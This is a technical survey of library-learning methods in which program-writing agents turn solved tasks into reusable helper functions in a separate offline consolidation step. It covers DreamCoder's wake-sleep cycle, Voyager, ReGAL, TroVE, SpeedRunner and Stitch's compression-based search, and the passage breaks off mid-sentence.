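# Turning solved tasks into reusable code libraries in a separate offline step

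## Solving tasks and building the library as two separate jobs

Library learning is a family of AI methods in which a system solves problems by writing programs, then turns pieces of those programs into functions that later programs can call. With these functions, a problem that once needed a long program may need only a short one. Researchers have tried these methods on list processing, drawing, word problems and computer games. In recent years, they have built them around large language models, which produce text and code from a written prompt.

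Some of these systems split the work between two processes. An *acting agent*, which may be a search program or a language model, solves one task at a time with the functions available to it. Between tasks, a separate *consolidation step* reviews many past solutions and edits the library. If the consolidation step does all the work of preparing for future tasks, designers could optimize the acting agent only for its current task, and the system would still become more capable over time. Whether existing systems work this way depends on how they build the library and whether the library is what improves their performance.

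### Three scripts and one function

A *task* is a problem together with some way of scoring an answer, and an *episode* is one attempt at one task, from its start to its final score. Questions about dates make convenient tasks. Stengel-Eskin, Prasad and Bansal (2024), in *REGAL*, used a set of them in which a language model has to write a short Python script that prints the answer. One question asks for the date ten days before Jane ran out of the 40 eggs that she bought on 9 May 2017 and ate at a rate of one a day. Here are three simpler questions of the same kind, each with a script that solves it:

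```python
from datetime import date
from dateutil.relativedelta import relativedelta

# Task 1: Today is 19 March 2021. What was the date a week ago?
today = date(2021, 3, 19)
answer = today - relativedelta(weeks=1)
print(answer.strftime("%m/%d/%Y"))        # 03/12/2021

# Task 2: A bill of 2 January 2024 went out 10 days late. When was it due to go out?
sent = date(2024, 1, 2)
answer = sent - relativedelta(days=10)
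print(answer.strftime("%m/%d/%Y"))        # 12/23/2023

# Task 3: Ann married on 1 June 2019, a year after she met Tom. When did they meet?
wedding = date(2019, 6, 1)
answer = wedding - relativedelta(years=1)
print(answer.strftime("%m/%d/%Y"))        # 06/01/2018
```

Each script is a *solution program*, the code that an acting agent wrote to solve one task. The operations that make a date, subtract a span of time and format the result are *primitives*: they were available before any learning took place. All three scripts subtract and format in the same way, so one function can do the work for all of them:

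```python
def date_before(start, gap):
    return (start - gap).strftime("%m/%d/%Y")

print(date_before(date(2021, 3, 19), relativedelta(weeks=1)))
print(date_before(date(2024, 1, 2), relativedelta(days=10)))
print(date_before(date(2019, 6, 1), relativedelta(years=1)))
```

`date_before` is a *helper function*, a named piece of code built from primitives or other helpers. A *library* is the stored set of such functions. Changing the first version into the second is *refactoring*, which means reorganizing code without changing its result. A computer can check that the result is the same by running both versions and comparing what they print. *Reuse* happens later, if the solution to a fourth question calls `date_before`.

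Terminology varies between research groups. Many recent papers use the term *skill*, which may mean a helper function with its documentation or, in other systems, a procedure written in plain English.

How general a function should be depends on the tasks still to come. `date_before` accepts any starting date and any gap, whereas a function that only goes back one year would fit only the third task. Yet the library that Stengel-Eskin and colleagues' method produced for date questions contained such a function, `get_date_one_year_ago()`, and it was among the common ones. A narrow function is worth having if the same narrow question keeps coming up.

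### The investment problem

Writing a general function takes effort now and saves effort on later tasks. Whoever writes it has to decide which parts should vary, choose a name that later readers will understand, and test the function on other inputs. If the first date question had been the only one, `date_before` would have saved nothing, because its definition and call together are three lines long, the same as the original script.

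*Bootstrap Learning via Modular Concept Discovery* (Dechter, Malmaud and colleagues, 2013) uses the example of producing the squares of 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8. One can write 4 × 4, 5 × 5 and so on, or build a squaring function and apply it to each number. The paper measures a set of programs by the number of distinct parts in it, counting a part that occurs in several programs only once. For the first square, plain multiplication needs four parts and the squaring function seven. Each further square adds three parts with plain multiplication and two with the squaring function. Plain multiplication therefore needs fewer parts for up to three squares, and by this measure it is the right choice for an agent that will never meet more. Both approaches need 13 parts for four squares, and for five the squaring function needs 15 against 16. This count is a rough stand-in for *description length*, the number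 of bits or symbols needed to write down a library and the solutions that use it.

An agent scored only on the current task has no incentive to write a general function, because the extra work doesn't raise its score and the benefit comes only in later tasks. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues likewise say that a single, isolated task gives no reason to write anything but a one-off script. They also describe running a language model on every question as a variable cost, which grows with the number of questions, and building a library as a fixed cost, paid once. The library can replace only part of the variable cost, since some model still has to run on every question, but a good library may let a small, cheap model do what would otherwise take a larger one.

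Better incentives would not be enough, because the agent also lacks information. It cannot tell from a single date question whether later questions will change the starting date, the gap or the format of the answer. A process that reads fifty solved questions can check which of these vary.

An acting agent may still write general functions. A language model trained on code by human programmers may well produce tidy functions even when nothing rewards it for doing so, and a function can be worth writing within a single episode if the task repeats the same operation many times. But a score on the current task does not reward a function's usefulness in other tasks.

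### Short-horizon does not mean few steps

An acting agent is *short-horizon* here if its designers optimize it only for the result of the current episode, however many steps that episode takes. In *Better, Faster, Stronger*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) let an agent take up to 2,000 actions in one episode of Crafter, a survival game modelled on Minecraft. They scored it by the share of 22 achievements it unlocked before it died or ran out of actions. An agent may have to gather wood long before it needs a tool, so it has to plan over many steps, but it is still short-horizon if nothing that happens after the episode affects what it is optimized for. A model that writes one script in a single step would not be short-horizon if its designers rewarded it for how well the next hundred tasks went.

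*MONA* (2025) makes a similar distinction in training. It proposes a way to limit multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent takes several steps to score well by a route the designers did not intend. It treats the size of a step and the length of the optimization horizon as separate settings. When the horizon is shorter than the episode, training does not push the agent towards rewards beyond the horizon. MONA's horizon can be as short as one step, but when solving tasks and building the library are separate jobs, the horizon is the whole episode and the boundary that matters is between one task and the next.

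Most of the systems built on language models do not train the model between tasks. Only the library and the text of the prompt change. The incentives in such a system come from the instructions in the prompt and the criteria used to check outputs, both of which can differ between parts of the system. A later section covers these incentives formally.

### Who writes the library

In the simplest arrangement, the agent that solves the tasks also builds the library. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2023) built such an agent, Voyager, for Minecraft, a game in which players gather materials and craft tools from them. The language model GPT-4 proposes a task, such as crafting a stone shovel, and writes a program to carry it out. The system runs the program in the game and adds any error messages and material shortages to the prompt for another attempt. A second instance of GPT-4 judges whether the program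 has completed the task. If it has, the system immediately stores the program in the library, indexed by a numerical encoding of its description. After four unsuccessful rounds, the agent moves on to another task. For each new task, the system retrieves the five most relevant programs from the library and adds them to the prompt.

Voyager deals with the investment problem through its prompt, which tells GPT-4 that its function "will be reused for building more complex functions" and should therefore be generic. But before storing a program, Voyager checks only whether it has completed the current task. It never tests whether the function works elsewhere, so the function's generality depends on how well GPT-4 follows that instruction.

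The library helped mostly on later and harder tasks. In the first run, where the agent starts with nothing, it reached wooden tools after an average of 6 rounds of prompting with the library and 7 without, and stone tools after 11 with and 9 without. Iron tools took 21 rounds with the library and 29 without, and one of three runs with the library reached diamond tools, while none did without it. Wang and colleagues then put the agent into a new world with an empty inventory and gave it four tasks it had not seen, with three attempts at each. With its library, the agent succeeded in all twelve attempts and needed 18 to 21 rounds on average, depending on the task. Without the library, it succeeded in eleven and needed 26 to 36. AutoGPT, a general-purpose agent that had failed every attempt, succeeded in four of twelve once it had Voyager's library. Three runs per condition are few, and results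 varied widely between runs, but they fit the expectation that a library helps little or not at all early on and more later.

The evidence that the stored functions were general is weaker. When Huang and colleagues ran Voyager in Crafter, its functions almost never called one another, and the agent kept repeating the same combat routine inside new functions instead of moving it into a shared one. They had to adapt Voyager for this test, using a different model and without retrying failed skills from the same state, so the result may understate how well the original works. It still suggests that asking for reusable code is not enough to produce a well-organized library.

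In a second arrangement, the acting agent also writes functions while it answers, but a rule removes the ones it seldom uses. *TroVE* (Wang, Neubig and Fried, 2024) applies this to questions about mathematics, tables and images. For each question, the model produces several candidate solutions, some of which define a new function. The system keeps the one whose answer most of the others agree with, breaking ties in favour of the simpler program. It also periodically deletes functions whose number of uses falls below a threshold that grows with the logarithm of the number of questions handled so far. TroVE only partly has a separate consolidation step. The trimming looks across many tasks, which the model answering a single question cannot do, but it can only delete functions. No process reads a batch of past solutions and writes a better function from them, so every function in the library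 began as part of an answer to one particular question.

In the third arrangement, a separate process writes the library. *DreamCoder* (Ellis, Wong and colleagues, 2020) searches for solutions while the library stays fixed, then rewrites the solutions to bring out their common parts and adds those parts to the library. ReGAL (Stengel-Eskin and colleagues) gives a language model batches of related programs and asks it for shared helper functions. SpeedRunner (Huang and colleagues) lets an acting agent play through ten episodes, then gives the recorded actions to a coding agent, a language model that can run code and edit files, which revises the library.

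Solving tasks and building the library are separate processes with different inputs, but the same model can do both. SpeedRunner used GPT-5.4-mini for both the acting agent and the coding agent. ReGAL divided the work among more models. GPT-3.5 wrote the library, several other models then used it, and the solution programs came from a prepared set, some of them written by yet other models. ReGAL also finishes building the library before its test begins, whereas DreamCoder and SpeedRunner alternate between the two jobs, so that a better library leads to new solutions, which feed the next revision. Offline library building can also work when the tasks aren't known in advance. Huang and colleagues call their setting online because tasks arrive one after another and never return, but the editing still takes place between episodes.

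### From 2013 to the coding agents

Dechter and colleagues had already alternated between solving and consolidating. Their algorithm, E.C., lists the programs that its current library makes most probable and checks which tasks they solve. It then picks solutions that share as many parts as possible, adds the shared parts to the library, and makes the frequently used ones more probable in the next round. They compared the idea to a programmer who notices that a few subroutines keep coming up and collects them in a library before starting a larger project.

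In one experiment, the tasks were 1,000 polynomials of degree two or less. The starting library contained the numbers 0 and 1, addition, multiplication and four basic operations for combining functions. E.C. tried 10,000 programs in each of 15 rounds and solved nearly all the tasks. A plain search through the same total number of programs, 150,000, all built from the starting library, solved 27. E.C.'s advantage therefore didn't come from trying more programs, though the comparison doesn't count the computation spent on consolidation. It also doesn't separate the effect of the new functions from that of the new probabilities, since both changed after every round.

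The same experiments showed how much the method depends on early success. Removing either the constant or the linear functions from the task set did no harm, but removing both made the results much worse. When only quadratics with all coefficients above 1 remained, the first round solved no tasks, so there were no solutions to consolidate. In another test, which used all 272 logical functions of up to three inputs, most of ten runs stalled with about half the tasks solved. Dechter and colleagues attributed such plateaus to the procedure's circularity, since it searches only among programs that resemble those it has already found.

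The idea of reusable parts is older than E.C., with forerunners in inductive logic programming and genetic programming in the 1980s and 1990s. Later systems mainly changed how the search is done and what the consolidation step takes as input. Ellis and colleagues added a neural network to guide the search, first in EC² and then, on a larger scale, in DreamCoder. These systems worked in the lambda calculus, a compact mathematical notation that suits exact search but that few programmers use. In 2023, Voyager showed that a language model could fill a library with ordinary code. ReGAL and TroVE brought library learning to Python in 2024, with ReGAL using a language model to do the refactoring. By 2026, SpeedRunner used a coding agent for the consolidation step and gave it the record of everything the acting agent had done, including failures, instead of a set of finished programs.

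## DreamCoder's wake-sleep cycle

DreamCoder alternates between solving and consolidating, as E.C. does, but it adds a neural network to guide the search for programs, and its consolidation step rewrites solutions in many equivalent forms before looking for shared code. Ellis and colleagues first described the system in 2020 and published a peer-reviewed version in 2021. They took the name and general scheme from the wake-sleep algorithm of 1995, which trains two models in turn, each on data the other helps produce.

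The user supplies a base language of primitives and a set of training tasks, typically 100 to 200. Most tasks consist of a few examples of inputs and outputs. In one, [7, 2, 3] must become [4, 3, 8] and [3, 8] must become [9, 4], which a program can do by reversing the list and adding 1 to every number. The set needs some tasks that short programs in the base language can solve and some harder ones, and the two kinds must be similar enough that the same functions help with both. Easy list problems combined with hard graph problems would not work, because functions learned from lists would not help with graphs.

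Each cycle has a wake phase and two sleep phases. In the wake phase, the acting agent, a search program, tries to solve tasks. Abstraction sleep is the consolidation step, which turns the solutions into reusable library code. Dreaming sleep trains the network that guides the search. DreamCoder therefore changes both its library and the acting agent between tasks, unlike most systems built on language models.

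### The wake phase

During waking, the library and the network stay fixed. DreamCoder draws a random batch of training tasks (or all of them, if the set is small) and looks for programs that solve each one. The network, called the *recognition model*, takes a task's examples as input and outputs a probability for each library function. The search uses these probabilities to list whole programs, starting with the most probable, and runs each one on the examples until the time limit.

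DreamCoder lists only programs whose types fit together. *Neural networks for abstraction and reasoning* (Bober-Irizar and Banerjee, 2024) illustrates this with a toy language that has numbers, strings and an addition function for numbers, where `add 1 2` is valid and `add 1 'a'` is not. Most ways of combining functions break a type rule, so this restriction removes a large part of the search before any program runs.

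The number of programs the search tries depends on the domain and the time allowed. *Leveraging Language to Learn Program Abstractions and Search Heuristics* (2021), which builds on DreamCoder, allowed 1,800 seconds per task, as in the original graphics experiments. In *Human-like Few-Shot Learning via Bayesian Reasoning over Natural Language* (2023), which used DreamCoder as a baseline on number concepts, the search tried about 10,000 programs per task in 60 seconds.

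Several programs may solve the same task, and DreamCoder ranks them. The best one is

$$\rho_x = \underset{\rho}{\arg\max}\; P[x \mid \rho]\; P[\rho \mid L] \qquad \text{for each task } x \in X$$

Here $X$ is the set of training tasks and $x$ is one of them. $\rho$ (rho) is any program, $\rho_x$ is the program chosen for task $x$, and $L$ is the library, including a weight for each function. "Arg max" means the program that maximizes the expression after it.

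$P[x \mid \rho]$ is the probability of the task's data given the program. For tasks with inputs and outputs, it is 1 if the program reproduces every example and 0 otherwise. $P[\rho \mid L]$ is the probability of getting the program by picking functions at random from the library according to their weights. Each additional part multiplies this probability by a number below 1, so shorter programs generally score higher. The product of the two terms is proportional to $P[\rho \mid x, L]$, the probability of the program given the task and the library. Neither term depends on future tasks, which matters for the discussion of incentives in a later section.

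For each task, DreamCoder keeps the programs with the highest values of this product, up to five. Keeping more than one helps the consolidation step because a slightly longer solution may share more code with the solutions to other tasks.

### Abstraction sleep

In abstraction sleep the solutions are fixed and the library changes. DreamCoder looks for the library

$$L = \underset{L}{\arg\max}\; P[L] \prod_{x \in X}\; \max_{\rho \text{ a refactoring of } \rho_x} P[x \mid \rho]\; P[\rho \mid L]$$

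The prior probability $P[L]$ favours small libraries, since it falls as the functions in the library get longer. The $\prod$ multiplies the scores of all the tasks. For each task, the inner "max" picks the refactoring of the solution that scores best with the library under consideration. For simplicity, the equation shows one solution $\rho_x$ per task, but the actual calculation uses all the programs kept during waking.

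Adding a function lowers $P[L]$ because it makes the library longer, but it raises the other terms if it makes enough solutions shorter. For example, if one solution adds 1 to the first element of a list and another contains the expression 1 + 1, a function that adds 1 to its input would shorten both. DreamCoder adds the function that raises the total score most, repeats this until no candidate raises it further, and then re-estimates the weights. The next section explains this trade-off in terms of description length.

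Shared code isn't always visible in the solutions the search finds. Ellis and colleagues give the example of two programs written with only basic operations and recursion (a function calling itself). One doubles every element of a list and the other subtracts 1 from every element. As written, they have few useful parts in common, but each can be rewritten as a longer equivalent that separates walking through the list from the operation on each element. The code for walking through the list is then the same in both, and DreamCoder stores it as a new function. This function is `map`, which is standard in modern programming languages and applies any operation to every element. To find it, DreamCoder considered about 10<sup>14</sup> ways of rewriting the programs. It stored them in a compact shared structure instead of listing them one by one.

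### Dreaming sleep

The recognition model needs many examples of tasks paired with programs, and 100 to 200 tasks are too few to train a large neural network. DreamCoder gets the rest by inventing tasks:

$$\text{train } Q(\rho \mid x) \approx P[\rho \mid x, L], \qquad x \sim X \text{ (replay)} \;\text{ or }\; x \sim L \text{ (fantasy)}$$

$Q(\rho \mid x)$ is the probability the recognition model assigns to program $\rho$ given task $x$. Training brings it close (≈) to $P[\rho \mid x, L]$, the quantity that the wake phase is designed to maximize. The sign ∼ means "drawn from". In a *replay*, the task comes from the training set and the program is a solution that the search found during the wake phase. In a *fantasy*, both come from the library. Ellis and colleagues used equal shares of replays and fantasies.

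To invent a task, DreamCoder assembles a random program from library functions and runs it on inputs taken from the real training tasks. The inputs and outputs form the new task. DreamCoder then trains the network to predict the most probable program with the same behaviour, which may be simpler than the program that produced the data. The original wake-sleep algorithm would train the network to recover the program that produced the data. To find the most probable programs with little compute, DreamCoder lists programs in order of their probability under the library, runs them, and records the best program for each behaviour it encounters.

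This choice of training target removes duplicates from the search. The number 3 can be written as 1 + (1 + 1), (1 + 1) + 1 or 1 + (1 + (1 + 0)), and a search that tries all of these repeats work. If the network always learns the same form, it can give the others almost no probability, but it needs to take context into account to do so. DreamCoder's network outputs probabilities that depend on the function directly above in the program and on which of its arguments comes next. It can therefore rule out 0 as an argument of addition and still allow it elsewhere. The network runs only once per task, so the search remains fast.

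Ellis and colleagues tested the two design choices together and separately by training four networks on a small arithmetic language and drawing 500 programs from each. With both choices, 97.9% of nested additions were grouped to the right and 2.5% of additions included a zero, compared with 63.0% and 37.4% with neither. Context alone made little difference. The new training target alone nearly eliminated the added zeros, but only because that network had learned never to use 0.

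The invented tasks improve as the library improves. In the drawing experiments, random programs at the start of learning mostly produced single line segments, so the network could learn little from them. After 20 cycles, random programs produced elaborate figures that combined learned functions in ways not seen in the training tasks.

### Shallower and broader, then narrower

A search for a program is a series of choices, and at each one the search program picks a function to put in the next position. The *depth* of the search is the number of choices, which is the size of the program. Its *breadth* is the number of functions with a substantial probability at each choice. The difficulty grows roughly as

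$$\text{breadth}^{\,\text{depth}}$$

If a library has ten equally likely functions and a task's shortest solution has eight parts, the search may have to go through 10<sup>8</sup>, or 100 million, programs. If consolidation adds a function that replaces four of those parts, the solution has five parts and the library has eleven functions, so the number falls to 11<sup>5</sup>, about 161,000. If the network can then narrow each choice to three plausible functions, 3<sup>5</sup>, or 243, programs remain.

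If the new function does not help with the task, the solution still has eight parts, and the same arithmetic gives 11<sup>8</sup>, or about 214 million, more than twice the original number. A growing library therefore makes some searches harder unless something steers them away from irrelevant functions. In DreamCoder, the recognition model does this.

The library and the network also have to suit each other. *Bayesian Program Learning by Decompiling Amortized Knowledge* (Palmarini, Lucas and Siddharth, 2023) notes that when a task has several solutions, shortening one of them helps little if the network steers the search towards another. In DreamCoder, the network influences the library only through the programs it helps the search find.

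### From filter to sort

DreamCoder's best-known example comes from list processing, where it trained on 109 tasks and built a library of around 20 functions. It first learned `filter`, which keeps the elements of a list that pass a test. It used `filter` to build a function for the largest element, used that function in another for the nth largest, and finally solved the task of sorting a list. Translated from the lambda calculus into Python, the chain could look like this:

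```python
def keep(test, xs):          # "filter": the elements that pass a test
    return [x for x in xs if test(x)]

def maximum(xs):             # an element that no other element exceeds
    return keep(lambda x: not keep(lambda y: y > x, xs), xs)[0]

def nth_largest(xs, n):      # the largest x that at least n elements equal or exceed
    return maximum(keep(lambda x: len(keep(lambda y: y >= x, xs)) >= n, xs))

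def sort(xs):                # here from the largest element down
    return [nth_largest(xs, n + 1) for n in range(len(xs))]
```

A typical DreamCoder solution to the sorting task needs five function calls with the learned library. After six cycles, the search found it in less than ten minutes. Written in the starting primitives, the same program has 32 calls, and Ellis and colleagues estimate that a brute-force search would need more than 10<sup>72</sup> years to find it.

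The method sorts inefficiently because it goes through the list repeatedly for every position. DreamCoder scores programs on shortness and correct outputs, not running time. The chain of functions depended on the training set, which had to contain tasks that made each intermediate function worth storing.

### Results on text, drawings and physics

For text editing, DreamCoder trained on 128 automatically generated tasks and was then tested on 108 problems from a 2017 program synthesis competition. In a typical problem, the system is given an example such as "Alan Turing" becoming "A.T." and must write a program that does the same for other names. Before learning, it solved 4 of the 108 problems (3.7%) within ten minutes each. After learning, it solved 86 (79.6%), and the average search time fell from 235 to 40 seconds.

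DreamCoder solved 84.3% of the problems with an hour and eight processors per problem, compared with 82.4% for CVC4, the best entrant in the competition, under the same limits. The competition supplied a different hand-made set of primitives for each problem, whereas DreamCoder used a single learned library for all of them. Because the test problems came from a different source than the training tasks, these results are good evidence that learning carried over to new tasks. They don't show how much of the gain came from the library, because the network had been trained too.

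In the drawing experiment, programs control a pen to reproduce an image. Ellis and colleagues divided 160 images equally between training and testing. The learned library contained functions for polygons, circles and spirals, and one that repeats any drawing program around a centre. In a similar experiment with 107 towers of toy blocks, the learned library included arches, staircases and bridges. DreamCoder solved nearly all the held-out tasks in both domains.

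The physics experiment used 60 laws and mathematical identities from exam revision sheets. Each task consisted of numerical data that obeyed one of them. DreamCoder started with arithmetic and general list functions such as `map`, and after eight cycles it had learned 93% of the laws. Along the way it built functions for adding vectors and measuring their length, then a general inverse-square pattern that fits both Newton's law of gravitation and Coulomb's law of electric force. The 2021 version reports that 93% was the best of five runs and that the average was 84.3%. Both figures cover the laws the system was learning from, so they don't measure how well the library works on new laws.

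### What each phase contributed

To separate the contributions of the two sleep phases, Ellis and colleagues tested one version of the system without abstraction, so its library never grew, and another without dreaming, so no network guided its search. On held-out drawing and tower tasks, neither version solved more than 60%, while the full system solved nearly 100%. These gaps leave little doubt that both phases mattered in these two domains. In all six domains in this comparison, the full system did at least as well as the best alternative.

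Another pair of baselines, one with a network and one without, tested the value of finding shared code. They added complete solutions to the library as new functions. They could reuse a solution whole or as a building block, but they never isolated the code that several solutions shared. These baselines also did no better than the full system in any domain.

Searching longer did not make up for the lack of a library. Plain enumeration of programs in the base language had 24 hours per task and tested up to 400 million programs, while DreamCoder, once trained, found solutions in an average of 54 seconds and a median of 15. DreamCoder's times exclude training, which typically took about a day on 20 to 100 processors. If each enumeration ran on one processor, a hundred test tasks would use 100 processor-days, about as much as the largest of those training runs. Compute was not strictly matched,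 but the baseline had a substantial amount.

It is less clear how much the elaborate refactoring added. DreamCoder's predecessor, EC², finds shared code in a simpler way and lacks DreamCoder's method for avoiding duplicate programs. Ellis and colleagues gave EC² the same random batches of tasks as DreamCoder for a fairer comparison. DreamCoder's advantage was largest on list processing and modest on drawings and towers. On the physics laws, EC² averaged 81.1% over three runs, only about three points less than DreamCoder.

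Ellis and colleagues also examined library depth. A library is deep if its functions call other learned functions, which call others in turn, as in the sorting example. Across domains, deeper libraries went with more tasks solved, with a correlation of 0.79. The number of functions also correlated with tasks solved, but less strongly. The correlation with depth can't show that depth causes success, because each data point is one cycle of one run, and as a run goes on, the library gets deeper while the network also gets more training. Solving harder tasks also gives the consolidation step more material for deep functions. At any given depth, systems with a recognition model solved more tasks than those without one, so the library alone did not determine performance.

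### Limits

People gave DreamCoder a starting set of operations for each domain. For list processing, these included `map`, `fold` (which combines the elements of a list into one result), and tests for prime and square numbers. For drawing, they included loops and a way to save and restore the pen's position. People also chose the type of network for each domain, such as one suited to images.

In one experiment, Ellis and colleagues removed most of this help, leaving only a few operations from the 1959 version of Lisp and a general form of recursion. DreamCoder solved all 20 introductory programming tasks and rediscovered `map`, `fold` and other standard functions, whereas EC² failed on the harder tasks. DreamCoder took about five days on 64 processors, or roughly a year of processor time, to learn functions that modern programming languages already provide. Ellis and colleagues concluded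 that starting with so little was unlikely to be the best way forward.

The starting language also mattered in later work on the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, a set of puzzles in which the solver has to infer how one coloured grid turns into another. An earlier attempt to use DreamCoder on the corpus had covered 36 selected tasks with five primitives. Bober-Irizar and Banerjee designed a richer typed language and a new recognition model, and their version solved three times as many tasks. They still had to work out themselves which basic operations the puzzles needed.

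All these languages are small and strictly typed, and their programs are far shorter than ordinary software. DreamCoder builds its learned functions from existing types and operations. It does not invent new data types or new ways of organizing a program, and Ellis and colleagues name both as open problems.

Like E.C., DreamCoder builds functions only from tasks it has solved, because it needs solutions to refactor. The tasks it invents train the network but don't directly add anything to the library. A function needed for unsolved tasks will therefore enter the library only if it also shortens solutions to tasks DreamCoder has solved.

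### Later versions

Most later work tried to reduce the computation needed for search or to give the system more to learn from. *Leveraging Language to Learn Program Abstractions and Search Heuristics* presents LAPS, which adds natural-language descriptions of the tasks to help guide both the search and the choice of functions.

Palmarini and colleagues used the recognition model to choose the library functions. Since the network produces probabilities for any task, including unsolved ones, it may point to useful functions that do not appear often enough in past solutions. One of their measures is the share of the difficulty of producing a program that would disappear if a function came for free:

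$$\frac{n \log q(f)}{\log q(\rho)}$$

Here $q(\rho)$ is the network's probability of producing the whole program, $q(f)$ is its probability of producing the function, and $n$ is the number of times the function occurs in the program. For example, if the program has a probability of one in a million and uses a function with a probability of one in a thousand once, the measure is 0.5. Palmarini and colleagues report faster learning and better results on new tasks in a range of domains, particularly when few solutions were available.

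In *LILO*, Grand, Wong and colleagues (2023) put DreamCoder's computing time at more than two processor-months per domain, and observed that it spends much of this time discovering basic functions that programmers already know. In their system, a language model first proposes programs from a description of the task, and a search like DreamCoder's can then look for others. On text editing, LILO learned a function that matches any vowel. A blind search would have had to look through 26<sup>5</sup> combinations of letters, nearly 12 million, to find it. In all three domains tested, LILO solved more tasks than a version of DreamCoder that also used language. It kept the separate consolidation step but replaced DreamCoder's compression algorithm with a much faster one called Stitch.

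## Finding shared code by compression

A consolidation step needs a rule for deciding which pieces of code should become helper functions. DreamCoder, Stitch and several related tools use compression, adding a function only if it removes more code from the solution programs than its definition adds to the library.

### Library length plus solution length

DreamCoder looks for the library that maximizes a product of probabilities, and Ellis and colleagues note that this is the same as minimizing a description length. Logarithms connect the two. In the most efficient code, something with probability $p$ takes $-\log_2 p$ bits to write down, which is 1 bit for a probability of 1/2 and 3 bits for 1/8. Multiplying probabilities adds lengths, so the most probable library is also the one with the shortest total:

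$$L = \underset{L}{\arg\min}\;\Big( -\log P[L] \;+\; \sum_{x \in X}\; \min_{\rho \text{ a refactoring of } \rho_x} -\log\big( P[x \mid \rho]\, P[\rho \mid L] \big) \Big)$$

The term $-\log P[L]$ is the length of the library. The sum adds up the lengths of the solutions, each in its shortest available refactoring. If a program reproduces all of a task's examples, $P[x \mid \rho]$ is 1 and its logarithm is 0, so only the program's length remains. *Do Neurons Dream of Primitive Operators?* (2026) uses the objective to find basic operations for describing events, and reduces it to the length of the library plus the length of each program given the library.

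The number of bits per symbol depends on the library. With ten equally likely functions, each choice takes about 3.3 bits, and with eleven it takes about 3.5. A new function therefore adds slightly to the bits needed for every other symbol. Counting symbols ignores this effect, but it is close enough to show how the trade-off works.

### Counting symbols

Bowers, Olausson and colleagues (2023), in *Top-Down Synthesis for Library Learning*, introduced Stitch with an example of three short programs. In ordinary notation, they look like this:

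```python
# Before                                  symbols
3 + (2 + 4) * 2                         # 7
map(lambda x: 3 + 4 * (3 + x), xs)      # 9
2 * (3 + x * (2 + 1))                   # 9

# After, with fn0(a, b) = 3 + a * b
fn0(2 + 4, 2)                           # 5
map(lambda x: fn0(4, 3 + x), xs)        # 7
2 * fn0(x, 2 + 1)                       # 7
```

The count includes numbers, operators, variables and function names, but not brackets, commas or `lambda x`. The *corpus* (the whole set of programs) has 25 symbols before the change and 19 after. Adding the five symbols in the body of `fn0` (3, +, `a`, * and `b`) brings the new total to 24, so the function saves one symbol overall.

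Each use of `fn0` replaces three symbols (3, + and *) with one, so it saves two. With $n$ uses, the net saving is $2n - 5$ symbols. Three uses save one symbol, two would have added one, and ten would save 15.

However, a smaller function that only adds 3 to its input does as well as `fn0` on the plain count. It fits in four places, because the second program also contains 3 + x. Each use saves one symbol and its definition takes three, so the net saving is one symbol. Bowers and colleagues treat `fn0` as the best choice. As a rough guide, they multiply the size of a function by the number of places where it fits, which gives 15 for `fn0` and 12 for the smaller function. A good function has to be general enough to fit in many places and specific enough to replace a lot of code in each.

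Stitch itself scores a function $A$ on a corpus $\mathcal{P}$ by the reduction in total cost:

$$U(A) = \text{cost}(\mathcal{P}) - \text{cost}(\text{rewritten } \mathcal{P}) - \text{cost}(A)$$

In their experiments, Bowers and colleagues counted each symbol as 100, and each lambda and each application of a function to an argument as 1. By this measure, `fn0` gains 102 with three uses and loses 100 with two. Stitch also counts the saving from passing an argument once when the function's body uses it several times, as in a function that squares its input. To avoid overfitting, it rejects functions that help with only one task.

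The choice of what to count can reverse the decision. Chu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *ReLay*, apply a search based on Stitch to Python programs that draw the physical layouts of analog circuits. They measure length in *tokens*, the names, numbers and symbols of the source code, and score a function as

$$U = n(f - \kappa) - d - 2p$$

Here $n$ is the number of uses, $f$ the number of tokens the function replaces in each use, $\kappa$ (kappa) the length of a call and $d$ the length of the definition. The last term counts two tokens for each of the $p$ programs that must import the function. If the three programs above had to import `fn0`, each would save two symbols and add two for the import. The savings would then never offset the length of the definition, no matter how many programs used the function once each.

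### Why finding the best function is hard

It is easy to check the value of `fn0` once someone has proposed it, but finding it is harder because any fragment of any program could be a starting point, and any combination of the fragment's parts could become arguments.

*Prospective Compression in Human Abstraction Learning* (Hernandez Cano, Zareski and colleagues, 2026) proves that even a very simple version of the problem is NP-complete, so no known method solves every case quickly as the problem grows. In this version, all programs are rows of symbols of the same length, and a helper function fixes the symbols at certain positions. The function's value is the number of fixed positions times the number of programs that match them. Fixing more positions captures more code per program but leaves fewer matching programs, and the best balance depends on which positions are chosen together. Real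 programs are harder still because they are trees, and a function may fit at several places in each one.

Practical tools cope by storing many candidates compactly, ruling out large groups of them at once, or accepting an approximate answer.

### Version spaces

DreamCoder's search has an additional difficulty: as its discovery of `map` showed, two programs may share code only after rewriting. It produces the rewritten forms by running evaluation backwards. Evaluating `(lambda z: z + z)(x)` gives `x + x`, so the backward step replaces `x + x` with the longer form. Bowers and colleagues work through this step for the same two tasks, doubling the numbers in a list and subtracting 1 from them. In Python, the part that adds each new element to the result might look like this:

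```python
# As first written
[x + x] + rest
[x - 1] + rest

# After one backward step
[(lambda z: z + z)(x)] + rest
[(lambda z: z - 1)(x)] + rest
```

Both lines now have the form `[f(x)] + rest`, and a function that takes `f` as an argument can replace the surrounding code in both programs.

The number of possible rewrites grows quickly because the choices multiply. If an expression has two independent parts and each can take 100 forms, the whole expression can take 10,000. A *version space* stores each part's forms only once, so it needs about 200 entries. The 10<sup>14</sup> refactorings that led to `map` fitted into a version space of about 10<sup>6</sup> nodes. Ellis and colleagues built it in minutes and estimate that listing the refactorings individually would have taken centuries.

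The version space grows moderately with the length of the programs but exponentially with the number of backward steps, of which Ellis and colleagues normally allowed three. Even with this saving, longer programs and larger collections exhaust time and memory, a problem Stitch was designed to avoid.

### Stitch

Stitch doesn't rewrite the programs first. It builds a function from the top down and uses the corpus to decide which partial functions are worth pursuing. It starts with a single *hole*, written ??, which stands for code not yet chosen, and then fills in one part at a time:

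1. `??` matches every piece of code in the corpus.
2. `3 + ??` matches four places in the three example programs.
3. `3 + ?? * ??` matches three places. Turning the remaining holes into arguments gives `fn0`.

Filling a hole makes a function more specific, so it never adds matches. If a partial function matches nowhere, as with `4 + ??`, Stitch can discard it along with every function that could be made by filling its holes.

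The same fact gives a limit on how much any of these functions could save. At best, a function would reduce each matching piece of code to nothing, so the saving cannot exceed the total size of the matches:

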